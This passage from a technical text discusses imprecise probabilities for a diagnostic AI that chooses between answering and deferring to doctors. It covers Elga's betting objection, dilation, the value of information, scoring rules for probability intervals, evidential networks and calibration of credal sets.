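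An audit could help distinguish these situations. Suppose it shows that the system is right for between 76% and 80% of these patients overall, but not which ones it does badly on. Answering for everyone is then worth between 40 and 200 points. A hospital that applies maximin to the policy as a whole will answer for all 1,000 patients, while one that applies it to each patient separately will defer on all of them and get 0. The philosopher Adam Elga's objection to imprecise probabilities uses just two bets. An agent may refuse either bet, even though accepting both guarantees a profit.

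## Sequences of choices and new evidence

Elga's two bets cause a problem only because one choice follows another. Two more problems arise when evidence comes between choices. New evidence can widen a probability interval whatever the evidence turns out to be, and a system that foresees this may prefer not to see the evidence, even if it is free. Some of these problems come from the sets of probabilities and how the system updates them, and others from the rules for acting on the sets, which a designer can replace.

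### Two bets and a certain profit

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste. This evidence doesn't seem to single out a probability that the next object will be toothpaste, so a defender of credal sets might give an interval such as 0.1 to 0.8. Let H be a claim with that interval, and suppose someone offers bet A on H and, immediately afterwards, bet B.

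| Choice | Payoff if H is true | Payoff if H is false | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | −10 | 15 | −5 to 12.5 |
| B only | 15 | −10 | −7.5 to 10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A Bayesian never refuses both bets, because at any single probability the expected payoffs of A and B add up to 5, so at least one of them is worth 2.5 or more. The Bayesian may take only one, since at a probability of 0.9, B alone is worth 12.5, which is more than the two together. But a system that uses the interval and considers each bet by itself will refuse both under maximin, because A could be worth as little as −5 and B as little as −7.5. Under maximality or E-admissibility, it may refuse both.

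Elga's main premise is that rejecting both bets can't be rational for someone who knows in advance that both are coming, whose view of H doesn't change, and who cares only about money. Accepting both would leave such a person 5 better off whatever happens. Elga concludes that perfect rationality requires a single probability, although different people might rationally hold different ones on the same evidence.

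Levi had already considered a similar case and accepted that refusing both can be permissible. He thought that forbidding it would impose "an excessive rigidity" on judgements of probability over time. Elga finds this implausible but admits he has no further argument against it.

Elga says a suitable pair of bets exists for any interval, however narrow, but a narrow interval limits the profit that can be lost. When two bets take opposite sides of the same claim, the certain profit that a system using maximin can pass up is less than the interval's width multiplied by the difference between the winning and losing payoffs (25 here). For an interval from 0.79 to 0.81, that is less than 0.5.

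### Looking ahead

A maximin system can avoid the trap by working backwards. If it has accepted A, it will accept B too, because the two together are worth a certain 5, while A alone could be worth −5. If it has refused A, it will refuse B too, because B alone could be worth −7.5. The choice about A is therefore between a certain 5 and 0, so the system accepts A. Sahlin and Weirich defend maximin against Elga's objection in *Unsharp sharpness*. Elga had originally counted maximin among the rules that fail, but conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012).

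This solution extends to any series of bets if the system knows which bets are coming and learns nothing along the way. At every step it ranks the ways it could continue by their lowest expected total payoff over the same set of distributions, so its later choices never conflict with its earlier plans.

It is hard for a system to know what is coming, because patients arrive unannounced. A system that judges each patient separately is like someone who hears about A but not about B. The earlier policy of deferring separately on each of 1,000 patients had this fault. A designer can do some of the planning by choosing a policy for the expected mix of patients. A Bayesian system avoids Elga's trap without planning.

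A system that looks ahead can still end up refusing both A and B if its rule permits more than one option. If it applies E-admissibility to the four plans in the table, it rejects "neither", because A alone is best when the probability of H is below 0.4, B alone is best above 0.6, and both together are best in between. But if it chooses "B only" and refuses A, E-admissibility permits it to refuse B as well when B comes up. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, object that Elga treats choosing a whole plan and choosing step by step as equivalent, which is valid for a single probability but not for a set. This explains the source of the problem, but a designer still has to decide whether the system should choose whole plans or choose step by step.

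### Ties between earlier and later choices

The obvious remedy is to require the system to carry out its plan. Elga's counterexample is Sally, who cares only about money and assigns rain a wide interval of probabilities. In one situation she is offered B after refusing A, and in another she is offered only B. Accepting B would have the same consequences in both situations, and so would refusing it. Elga therefore thinks the same choices must be rationally permissible in both, but the remedy forbids her to refuse B in the first situation and allows it in the second. Elga finds a rule against breaking plans implausible without further justification.

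Some theorists disagree, arguing that people who keep their plans sometimes do better by their own standards. This argument is stronger for software than for Sally, because a designer can choose the plan and build a system that carries it out without reconsidering.

Another proposal permits each refusal but counts the pair as irrational. Elga objects that if perfect rationality includes avoiding irrational pairs, Sally's earlier refusal still restricts what she may do now, even though it doesn't change how much money she stands to win or lose now.

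Another proposal is that choices change the probabilities. If Sally refused A, she would rule out every probability at which refusing it was a mistake. That would leave an interval from 0.6 to 0.8, so she would accept B. But by the same rule, putting on a raincoat would give her a reason to expect rain. A diagnostic system would narrow its interval from 0.60–0.96 to 0.60–0.75 because it had deferred, even though it had learned nothing about the patient.

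A system could instead evaluate every bet at the midpoint of the interval, 0.45, which makes A worth 3.75 and B worth 1.25, so it would accept both. Elga objects that anyone who thinks the evidence is too thin for a probability of exactly 45% should find it just as odd to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if H is true.

Betting by midpoints can also cause losses. The three networks in the earlier table gave intervals for diseases A, B and C with midpoints of 0.80, 0.165 and 0.085, which add up to 1.05. A system that valued bets at these midpoints would pay 1.05 for three tickets, one on each disease, although exactly one ticket would pay out, and it would pay only 1. In his errata, Elga credits the philosopher Sarah Moss with showing that a person who bets by midpoints may bet in a way that no Bayesian would.

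Elga's argument thus counts against particular ways of choosing with a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that sets could be the right way to represent belief even if no good decision rule existed. It cites Bradley and Steele, who point out that the same reasoning would rule out goods that can't be ranked. Someone who can't rank two careers may also make a series of choices that ends badly, but that doesn't mean one career must be better or that the two are exactly equal. Moss goes further in *Credal Dilemmas* (2014), arguing that people's conflicting intuitions about such sequences are evidence for imprecise probabilities. These replies defend sets as an account of belief, but they are less help to a designer, who wants probabilities mainly as a basis for action.

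### White's coin

Dilation occurs when every possible result of an observation would widen a probability interval. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of it in 1993. In 2010, the philosopher Roger White made it a standard objection to credal sets with the following puzzle.

Suppose you know nothing about a claim X, so your probability interval for it runs from 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether X is true paints over a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. They write the true statement, "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. They toss the coin, and it lands with "X" showing. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

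Before the toss, the probability of heads was exactly 0.5. Suppose that X has probability *x*. "X" shows if X is true and the coin lands heads, which has probability 0.5*x*, or if X is false and the coin lands tails, which has probability 0.5(1 − *x*). These add up to 0.5, so the probability of heads, given that "X" is showing, is 0.5*x*/0.5 = *x*. If "not X" is showing, it is 1 − *x*. Since *x* could be anything from 0 to 1, the interval for heads after the toss runs from 0 to 1 whichever side is showing, and you knew before the toss that this would happen.

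A diagnostic system could face a milder version. Suppose its diagnosis is right for 80% of a large group of patients, so it answers for all of them. The hospital then introduces a scan that shows whether a patient has a certain marker, which nobody has studied. The marker is present in a share *r* of the patients for whom the diagnosis is right, where *r* could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. To keep the example simple, it is present in a share 1 − *r* of the others. For a patient with the marker, the probability that the diagnosis is right is

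0.8*r* / (0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*)),

which rises from 0.63 when *r* is 0.3 to 0.90 when *r* is 0.7. For a patient without the marker, the interval is the same, but the low end now belongs to an *r* of 0.7.

The system answers for everyone without the scan, but a system using maximin defers for everyone once it has the scan, because 0.63 is below 0.75 whether or not the marker is present. A system that defers whenever the interval is wider than, say, 0.2 does the same. In both cases, receiving the scan result causes the system to defer, whatever the result is.

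### Is the widening a mistake?

Joyce thinks the widening is correct. He says one event can seem uninformative about another either because the two are independent or because nobody knows how they are connected. In White's puzzle, what the coin shows is strongly connected with heads, and only the direction of the connection is unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each reason properly but really disagree. Members who are confident of X treat seeing "X" as good evidence of heads, while members who doubt X treat it as good evidence of tails.

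The marker example works the same way. If *r* is 0.7, the diagnosis has a 90% chance of being right with the marker and 63% without it, and if *r* is 0.3, the figures are reversed. The two scan results produce the same interval but different sets of distributions. A system that stored only the interval would lose this difference and couldn't use a later study of the marker. On Joyce's view, deferring also seems less absurd. The 80% described the whole group, but a patient with the marker belongs to a smaller group that the hospital knows little about. A specialist might know more.

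White objects that such sets break the Reflection Principle, according to which people who know what they will believe after learning more should already believe it. Applied to intervals, the principle would require an interval from 0 to 1 for heads before anyone has tossed the fair coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that every distribution in the set obeys the principle. If *r* is 0.7, for example, 62% of patients have the marker, and the weighted average of the two later probabilities is 0.62 × 0.90 + 0.38 × 0.63 = 0.80, the same as before the scan. Only the interval appears to break the principle, and it is an incomplete summary of the set. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, argues that Joyce's account combined with Reflection can still lead to inconsistent beliefs. Defenders of the account would then have to either give a compelling reason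 to reject Reflection or accept a precise probability in White's case.

The intuition that the coin's written side is irrelevant isn't reliable. A Bayesian who is 90% sure of X and sees "X" showing must raise the probability of heads from 50% to 90%, which many people would find just as surprising. Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum suggest that the puzzle seems strange because it involves learning that two claims are either both true or both false, which has unintuitive effects even with single probabilities.

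Pedersen and Wheeler show exactly when dilation can happen for a closed, convex credal set. Evidence dilates an event only if the two are positively correlated under some distributions in the set and negatively correlated under others. For each possible result, the distributions that come close to the lowest updated probability must all make the event and the result negatively correlated, and those that come close to the highest must all make them positively correlated. Dilation therefore can't occur if the event and the evidence are independent under every distribution, or if the direction of their correlation is known. For example, if *r* lay between 0.55 and 0.70, the interval would be 0.83 to 0.90 with the marker and 0.63 to 0.77 without it. A maximin system would then answer for patients with the marker and defer on the rest.

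Pedersen and Wheeler also think that some dilation results from a badly built model. They accept dilation when one toss of a fair coin may influence another in an unknown way, because learning how one toss landed then raises a question about the other. They disagree with Joyce about a puzzle equivalent to White's, in which someone tosses a fair coin and a coin of unknown bias, then announces whether the two results match. They agree with him that the announcement and the fair coin's result are dependent, but argue that the announcement can still be irrelevant to the estimate for the fair coin. This is possible because, with sets of probabilities, relevance need not run both ways. Learning how the fair coin landed would still widen the interval for a match. However, the two questions require differently constructed sets.

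They defend keeping the estimate at 0.5 by imagining an endless series of bets in which you guess how the fair coin landed each time the two coins match. If you guess by tossing a third coin that is also fair, you break even on average, whatever the bias of the other coin in the pair. But they acknowledge that random guessing also breaks even in their example of linked tosses, so we can't tell from the bets alone which kind of widening is a mistake. The marker is more like the linked tosses, because the hospital doesn't know how the marker is related to the diagnosis. So the wider interval is a fair warning on both their account and Joyce's.

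Dilation comes from updating every distribution in the set, so changing the decision rule doesn't remove it. Unlike Elga's bets, dilation is therefore an objection to the representation together with its usual updating rule. Kyburg's system avoids dilation by always using the most precise estimate available, which here would be the 80% for the whole group, but this conflicts with Bayesian updating. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that with sets of probabilities it is sometimes better to ignore information, even if it is relevant to the prediction, and that doing so avoids dilation.

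More data may also help if they narrow the range of *r*. A study of the marker would do this, but further records without scans would not. Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1997), in *Divisive conditioning*, show that in some models dilation occurs even as the amount of data grows without limit.

### Paying to stay ignorant

For a Bayesian, free information is never a bad thing on average. The statistician I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967, and Frank Ramsey had anticipated it. Let E(*a*) be the expected payoff of option *a*, let P(*e*) be the probability of a result *e*, and let E(*a* | *e*) be the expected payoff of *a* after seeing that result. Then

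Σ P(*e*) max E(*a* | *e*) ≥ max Σ P(*e*) E(*a* | *e*) = max E(*a*),

where each sum runs over the possible results and each maximum over the options. The left side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best option for each result. The right side is the value of choosing without looking. Looking can't be worse, because the agent could always choose the same option whatever the result.

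If the hospital knew that *r* was 0.7, answering for everyone would still be worth 0.2 per patient. With the scan, the system could answer only for the 62% of patients who have the marker, which would raise the value to 0.38, a gain of 0.18 per patient. If *r* were 0.5, the scan would not change the value.

Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with this result. Suppose a bet on White's coin wins 11 if it lands heads and loses 10 if it lands tails. Before the toss the bet is worth 0.5, so a maximin agent accepts it. Once the agent has seen the written side, the bet could be worth as little as −10, so the agent refuses it. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 0.5 to decide before looking. Similarly, a maximin system that expected to defer on every patient after the scan would give up as much as 0.2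 per patient to avoid the scan. Looking ahead solved maximin's problem with Elga's bets, but here it leads the system to turn down information.

The fault lies in the decision rule, since a Bayesian using any single *r* in the set, from 0.3 to 0.7, would either welcome the scan or be indifferent to it. The harm comes from applying maximin afresh after each result, because the worst case is an *r* of 0.3 for a patient with the marker and an *r* of 0.7 for a patient without it. These can't both be true, so a system that defers on everyone is guarding against a combination that no distribution in its set allows.

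A system that chooses a policy before the scan avoids this mistake, because it has to evaluate the whole policy at the same *r*:

| Policy | Expected payoff per patient, *r* from 0.3 to 0.7 |
|---|---|
| Answer for everyone | 0.20 |
| Answer only if the marker is present | −0.18 to 0.38 |
| Answer only if the marker is absent | −0.18 to 0.38 |
| Defer on everyone | 0 |

Maximin applied to policies selects answering for everyone, so the scan does no harm. If a study then showed that *r* was at least 0.6, answering only for patients with the marker would be worth at least 0.24, and maximin would select that policy instead. But the designer must hold the system to its policy, because maximin will again favour deferring if the system reconsiders once it has a patient's scan.

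Minimax regret also avoids the problem in this case, because the midpoint of the interval from 0.63 to 0.90 is 0.77, so the system still answers. E-admissibility permits both options, so the result depends on the default. If the default is to defer unless answering is determinately better, which may seem safe to a designer, the system defers on everyone, just as under maximin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele think that part of Good's result can be saved for imprecise probabilities.

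Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument assumes Bayesian agents are certain they will update correctly, and that without this certainty they too can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. Suppose *r* is known to be 0.7, but the software may read the scan backwards and answer only for patients without the marker, which would be worth −0.18. If the chance of this is above about 32%, the hospital does better not to use the scan. A Bayesian system avoids information because it might make an error, whereas a maximin system may avoid it even when it expects to follow its own rule perfectly.

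### A free second opinion

Consulting a person is also a way of getting information if the system makes the final decision itself. The difficulty doesn't arise when the system hands over the whole decision. But suppose the system can ask a radiologist for a second opinion at no cost and then either answer or defer to the doctor. Deferring is worth 0, as before, and the system's diagnosis is right with probability 0.80. Whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, the radiologist judges it correctly with a probability *d* somewhere between 0.5, which is no better than a coin toss, and 0.95.

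If she agrees, the probability that the diagnosis is right lies between 0.80 and 0.99, and the system answers. If she disagrees, the probability lies between 0.17 and 0.80, and a maximin system defers. Her agreement never lowers the probability, so this isn't dilation. But asking her and then deciding this way has an expected payoff of 1.4*d* − 0.6, which ranges from 0.10 to 0.73, while answering without asking is worth 0.20. A maximin system that looks ahead will therefore not ask, although asking is free and could add as much as 0.53 per patient.

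The loss of 0.10 occurs if her opinion is worthless, because she would then disagree half the time by chance and the system would withhold half of its answers for no reason. A Bayesian who knew this would ignore her opinion and lose nothing. Before asking, the maximin system considers the possibility that she is useless, but it can't rely on itself to ignore her opinion, because after she disagrees it will consider the possibility that she is excellent.

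A maximin system that doesn't look ahead would ask the radiologist and accept the possible loss. A system that looks ahead and uses minimax regret would also ask, because it could lose 0.10 by asking but miss a gain of 0.53 by not asking. The hospital could compare the radiologist's past opinions with known outcomes. If this showed that *d* was at least 0.58, asking would be worth more than 0.20 at every remaining value of *d*, and a maximin system that looks ahead would ask too. But the system would not collect this evidence itself, as with the doctors whom maximin bypasses.

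## Training and checking probability intervals

A hospital can assess a radiologist by comparing her past opinions with what later turned out to be true. Probability intervals are harder to check this way. If the probability that a diagnosis is right is given as 0.60 to 0.96, neither a right nor a wrong diagnosis contradicts that interval. Training is difficult for the same reason, because a network usually learns from such outcomes. Statisticians solved both problems long ago for single probabilities.

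### Scoring a single probability

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A system that gives its diagnosis a probability of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the diagnosis is right and 0.64 if it is wrong.

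A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect the lowest penalty by reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. For a forecaster who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q*, the expected Brier score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* = *p* and positive otherwise. A forecaster who believes 80% therefore expects a penalty of 0.16 for reporting honestly and 0.20 for claiming certainty. Some plausible penalties don't favor honest reports. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, the same forecaster would expect 0.32 for reporting honestly and 0.20 for claiming certainty.

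Strict propriety also makes training possible. If the diagnosis is right for 80% of patients with similar records, an estimate of 80% gets the lowest average Brier score for them, so a network can learn that figure even though no single record contains it. Chau and colleagues add that, in practice, networks trained with proper scores can still be overconfident.

### Why intervals have no such score

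The Brier score extends to an interval such as 0.60 to 0.90 in several natural ways. The last row of the table gives the penalties for a single probability of 0.75.

| Method | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores of the two ends | 0.085 | 0.585 |
| Use the end with the worse score | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Use the end with the better score | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Single probability of 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.5625 |

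With the first two methods, reporting 0.75 leads to a lower penalty than reporting the interval, whatever happens. With the third, the interval does better than 0.75, but the interval from 0 to 1 does better still. Its penalty is always zero, so every forecaster would report it.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, prove that the failure is general. They call a score for sets proper if an honest report does at least as well as any other under every distribution in the forecaster's set. A forecaster who knows nothing would honestly report "0 to 1". That set includes certainty that the event will happen and certainty that it won't, so "0 to 1" must score at least as well as any other report in both cases. If another forecaster believes the probability is exactly 80%, a proper score also requires "80%" to do at least as well in expectation as "0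 to 1". Since "0 to 1" never scores worse, the two reports must score the same whether or not the event happens. The same reasoning applies to any other interval, so a proper score must treat all reports equally for a given outcome, which gives forecasters no reason to be honest.

Three earlier results reach similar conclusions from different assumptions. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane considered forecasters who announce a lower and an upper probability. They proved that no score for these forecasts is strictly proper if it is a single real number that varies continuously with the report.

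In *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield (2017) asked whether someone who cares only about accuracy could have a reason to adopt an interval. She assumed that accuracy varies continuously with the probability, that certainty in the truth is perfectly accurate, and that no rival state of belief is more accurate than a single probability both when the diagnosis is right and when it is wrong. If we plot the penalty when the diagnosis is right against the penalty when it is wrong, the single probabilities from 0 to 1 form an unbroken curve. An interval can't lie on the lower-penalty side of this curve, because it would then be more accurate than some single probability in both cases. It must lie on the curve or on the higher-penalty side, so some single probability is at least as accurate in both cases. Schoenfield concludes that if evidence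 ever requires intervals, a concern for accuracy can't explain why rationality demands them.

In *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016), Conor Mayo-Wilson and Gregory Wheeler used a slightly more general version of the 2012 theorem to challenge Joyce, who had defended both credal sets and the view that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy. The theorem assumes that accuracy is a single number. It also assumes strict immodesty, which requires people with rational beliefs to judge those beliefs more accurate than any alternative. Joyce would give up measuring accuracy with a single number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler would weaken strict immodesty to let people with rational beliefs judge an alternative equally accurate, but not more accurate.

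These theorems mean that a designer can't rely on a penalty based on outcomes to ensure that intervals are reported honestly, though they don't show that it is wrong to believe or act on an interval. One way around the problem is to score a single number taken from each interval. *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities for a Medical Expert System*, an early paper that went online in 2013, converts experts' imprecise assessments into precise ones and applies the Brier score to those, so the width of the original interval has no effect on the score.

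### Outcomes that cannot separate two learners

Machine learning has a parallel result about second-order distributions. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) studied networks that learn to output such a distribution by minimizing a loss on observed outcomes. They showed that the losses proposed for this purpose do not reward the network for representing its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Their 2023 paper, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, extends the result to second-order losses in general.

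Two learners are enough to show why. One considers success rates of 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95 equally likely, and the other is sure that the rate is 0.80. Suppose a loss gives a reported second-order distribution *R* the penalty *L*(*R*, right) if the diagnosis is right and *L*(*R*, wrong) if it is wrong. Both learners think the diagnosis has an 80% chance of being right, so both expect a penalty of

0.8 *L*(*R*, right) + 0.2 *L*(*R*, wrong).

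Both learners have the same expected loss for any given report, so the same report is best for both. If the sure learner can minimize its expected loss only by reporting honestly, then the unsure learner does best by reporting that it is sure too.

The amount of data makes no difference either. In the original example, one patient has 5,000 similar cases and the other has five, but the success rate is 80% in both groups. The formula above gives the average loss over each group, so the same report minimizes it for both patients. This also holds if the network reports an interval instead of a second-order distribution. A trained network may still give the patient with five similar cases a wider interval, for instance because training stopped early or because the network blends information from neighbouring cases, but minimizing the loss doesn't require this.

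The argument doesn't apply to intervals whose width comes from another source, such as a count of cases or the range of an ensemble. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier, 2024) says it is not yet fully clear whether credal predictors built from ordinary labels have similar problems.

### Evidential networks

The result matters most for evidential networks, which produce a second-order distribution from a single network by outputting a virtual count for each class. Counts of 4 for "right" and 1 for "wrong" give "right" a mean probability of 0.80. For the same mean, a larger total count gives a narrower distribution.

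Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026), in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, write out the standard squared-error loss for these networks. The loss is the squared error of the mean plus a spread term, which is the sum of *m*(1 − *m*)/(*N* + 1) over the classes, where *m* is the mean for a class and *N* is the total count. With two classes and a mean of 0.80, the spread term is 0.32/(*N* + 1), or 0.053 for a total of 5 and 0.0006 for a total of 500. This term doesn't depend on the outcome, so multiplying both counts by 100 lowers the loss whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, even though the network has learned nothing more about the patient.

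To counter this, designers usually add a penalty for evidence assigned to the wrong classes. The spread then depends on the penalty's weight. Hayta and colleagues cite work by Mira Jürgens and others, who found that the estimated uncertainty of these networks depends strongly on such settings and need not vanish even with unlimited data. Hayta and colleagues also cite a more favourable study by Shen and others, in which evidential networks were good at detecting unfamiliar inputs even though their output shouldn't be read as Bayesian uncertainty.

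In experiments on recognizing spoken commands, Hayta and colleagues replaced the standard losses with simpler ones that depend only on the mean. Accuracy and the trade-off between coverage and selective accuracy stayed about the same. One of the simpler versions was an ordinary classifier. So an evidential network can rank cases well enough for deferral, but a hospital has no good reason to convert the network's reported spread into a range of payoffs.

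### Scores that depend on the decision rule

Singh and colleagues try to avoid the impossibility by involving the decision maker who will use the forecast. A forecaster with a probability interval may be unable to say which report is best, because one report does better under some distributions and another does better under others. If the decision maker announces a rule for resolving such conflicts, the forecaster can use the same rule to choose a report.

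Suppose a hospital announces that it uses maximin and pays the forecaster a fixed share of its own payoff. The forecaster can't gain by lying, since an honest report leads the hospital to the choice that is best by the rule they share. But the forecaster may not lose by lying either, because reports of 0.60 to 0.96 and 0.60 to 0.70 both lead the hospital to defer and so earn the same. Singh and colleagues prove that payments of this kind are never strictly proper for sets of distributions if the announced rule respects unanimity, meaning that it prefers one option to another whenever that option has the higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set.

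Their solution is to make the rule random. After receiving the report, the hospital draws a number between 0 and 1 and acts on the probability that far along the reported interval. The forecaster knows how the hospital will draw the number but not the result, and it evaluates the payoff for each possible draw at the same point in its real interval. If the draw is 0, the hospital uses the lower end of the reported interval and the forecaster uses the lower end of its real one, so the forecaster does best if the two match. If the draw is 1, the same applies to the upper ends. Only the honest interval is best for every draw. The method also requires each probability to have its own best action, which isn't true when the only choices are to answer or defer. A payment based on the Brier score would meet this requirement.

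Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane had proposed a different remedy, a lexicographic score. It consists of several numbers in a fixed order, and a later number matters only when the earlier ones are tied. They built one from the Brier score, and it is strictly proper for forecasters who use maximin, either alone or to choose among E-admissible reports.

Paying a maximin forecaster separately for each end of a probability interval preserves the interval, as a simple example shows. Suppose the forecaster reports *a* as the lower end and earns *a* − *a*²/2 if the diagnosis is right and −*a*²/2 if it is wrong. If the diagnosis has probability *p* of being right, the expected payment is *pa* − *a*²/2. For an interval of 0.60 to 0.96, the worst case is *p* = 0.60, so the best report is *a* = 0.60. A mirror-image payment for being wrong makes 0.96 the best report for the upper end. If the hospital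 instead adds the two payments together, the forecaster considers one worst case for the total, *p* = 0.60, and does best by reporting 0.60 for both ends.

The philosopher Jason Konek accepts that no score for intervals will work just like the Brier score, and regards this as inherent to imprecision. He has developed scores based on the Hurwicz rule, whose pessimism index determines how the score balances precision against caution.

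These proposals work for a forecaster that already has an interval and might misreport it, such as a human expert. A network in training has no such interval. Training adjusts its output toward whatever scores best on the recorded outcomes. If 80% of the diagnoses were right, reporting 0.80 for both ends scores best under both the random rule with Brier scores and the lexicographic rule, so the interval would shrink to a point. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

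### Several labels for each case

Collecting several labels per case can help when improving the loss function can't. Suppose many doctors label each case, and the learner must estimate the share who would give a particular diagnosis. A learner that is certain the share is 0.80 predicts that two randomly chosen doctors will both give the diagnosis 64% of the time. A learner that assigns equal probability to 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95 predicts 65.5%, because (0.65² + 0.80² + 0.95²)/3 = 0.655. Pairs of labels can therefore distinguish the two learners, even though both predict that a single doctor will give the diagnosis 80% of the time. With a hundred labels per case, the share can be observed almost directly.

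Two public datasets provide such labels. CIFAR-10H has about 51 human judgements for each of the 10,000 test photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as cats and ships. ChaosNLI consists of pairs of sentences that had divided an earlier group of five annotators. For each pair, 100 new people judged whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Javanmardi and colleagues use 3,113 of these pairs.

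The share of people who choose a label isn't the probability that the label is right. A hundred doctors who learned from the same textbook may agree on a wrong diagnosis, and an interval based on their agreement would be narrow and misleading. These labels are useful for deferral because they show where doctors disagree, but the hospital still needs patient outcomes to identify the doctors' mistakes.

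### When is an interval right?

The simplest way to extend calibration from single probabilities to intervals is to require that the success rate among cases with the same interval falls within that interval. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) proves that, if a version of this condition holds, the intervals give a correct range for the total payoff. For example, if 1,000 patients have an interval of 0.60 to 0.96, answering for all of them will bring between −600 and 840 points. The paper also notes that always predicting 0 to 1 is calibrated. The range would then be −3,000 to 1,000 points, which is correct but too wide to help in deciding whether to defer.

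A stricter standard is how often the set contains the true distribution for the individual case. Researchers call this share coverage, but "containment rate" avoids confusion with the share of cases a system decides itself. Since the widest possible set always contains the truth, researchers also measure how narrow the sets are. Löhr and colleagues define efficiency as 1 minus the average width and note that neither containment rate nor efficiency involves a decision rule. Two methods can therefore match on both measures but defer on different patients.

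A method's designer can often trade one measure for the other. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* builds intervals by shifting the outputs of a single trained network as far as possible while it still fits the data well enough. On CIFAR-10, it gave a better trade-off at high containment rates than the ensemble method based on relative likelihood. On ChaosNLI, it could produce sets with almost any containment rate, while each older method could reach only high rates or only low ones.

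Most hospitals have only one outcome per patient, so they can't measure containment directly. Statistical tests check a weaker condition. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier et al., 2023) tests whether some mixture of an ensemble's members is calibrated, and finds that ensembles of deep networks often fail. *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* (Jürgens et al., 2025) allows the mixture to vary from case to case, since one network may be better for young patients and another for old ones.

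Suppose two networks give probabilities of 0.70 and 0.90 that the diagnosis is right for each of 100 patients. If 80 diagnoses are right, an equal mixture of the two fits perfectly. If only 55 are right, even the lowest mixture, 0.70, predicts 15 too many. That gap is more than three standard deviations, so a test would reject the whole set of mixtures.

Passing such a test doesn't prove that the set contains the truth. In the earlier example of younger and older patients, an interval of 79% to 81% would pass a test on all the patients together, although the true rates for the two groups were 95% and 50%. A test on few cases can also miss a bad set.

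### Epistemic calibration

In *Can We Trust Our Models?*, Hoarau (2026) proposes a standard for second-order distributions called epistemic calibration. Among cases given the same second-order distribution, the success rate must equal that distribution's mean. Ordinary calibration groups cases by their mean alone, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose three networks give estimates of 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95 for each of 100 patients, and 0.79, 0.80 and 0.81 for each of another 100. Both sets of estimates have a mean of 0.80. If the diagnosis is right for 70 patients in the first group and 90 in the second, the overall success rate is 80%, so the system is calibrated in the ordinary sense but not epistemically.

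Hoarau proves that if a model is epistemically calibrated, the spread gives no information about the outcome beyond what the mean provides. This supports the Bayesian position on single decisions with fixed payoffs. If the model is calibrated in this sense, two patients with a mean of 80% are equally likely to have the right diagnosis, however much the networks disagree. If it isn't, because diagnoses are right less often for patients with a wide spread, a hospital can lower the estimates for those patients and keep using a single threshold.

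Equivalently, the variance of the predictions should equal their average squared distance from the actual success rate. For the first group above, the variance is 0.015 and the average squared distance from 0.70 is 0.025. The difference of 0.01 is the squared error of the mean, (0.80 − 0.70)². Meeting the standard therefore doesn't show that the spread matches the amount of evidence. If the success rate were 80%, networks that gave 0.60, 0.80 and 1.00 would pass, and so would networks that all gave 0.80.

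Hoarau's experiments measured the average gap between the two quantities. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, the gap on a simple artificial dataset fell from 0.07 with ten training cases to about 0.007 with more than 50. Random forests still did worst of the methods designed to produce a second-order distribution or an ensemble, both on that dataset and on CIFAR-10. Bayesian logistic regression, which separates two classes with a straight boundary, was almost perfect on the artificial data, which suited such a boundary, but second worst on CIFAR-10. A method's good result on one kind of data is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another.

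### Conformal credal sets

Conformal prediction uses cases with known answers to decide how large a set must be to contain the truth at a chosen rate. Javanmardi and colleagues apply it to credal sets. They train a model, then set aside calibration cases that many people have labeled. For each case, they measure the distance between the model's prediction and the distribution of the labels. They use these distances to choose a maximum distance, and the credal set for a new case contains every distribution within that distance of the model's prediction.

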